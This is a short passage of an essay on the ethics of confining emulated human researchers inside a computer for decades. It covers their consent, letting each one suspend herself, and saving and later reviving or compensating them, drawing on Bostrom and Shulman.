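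The original's consent may not be enough either. A researcher who agreed on the first day may feel differently after eighty years, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent doesn't reliably protect a digital mind. Since nobody outside can respond to a request to stop, the designers would have to let each researcher suspend herself. The computer could save her state so that people outside could revive and compensate her later, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest for early AI systems. The designers seem to owe her at least this, but it could also change the answer, because the researchers who stayed to write the final report might be those who minded confinement least.
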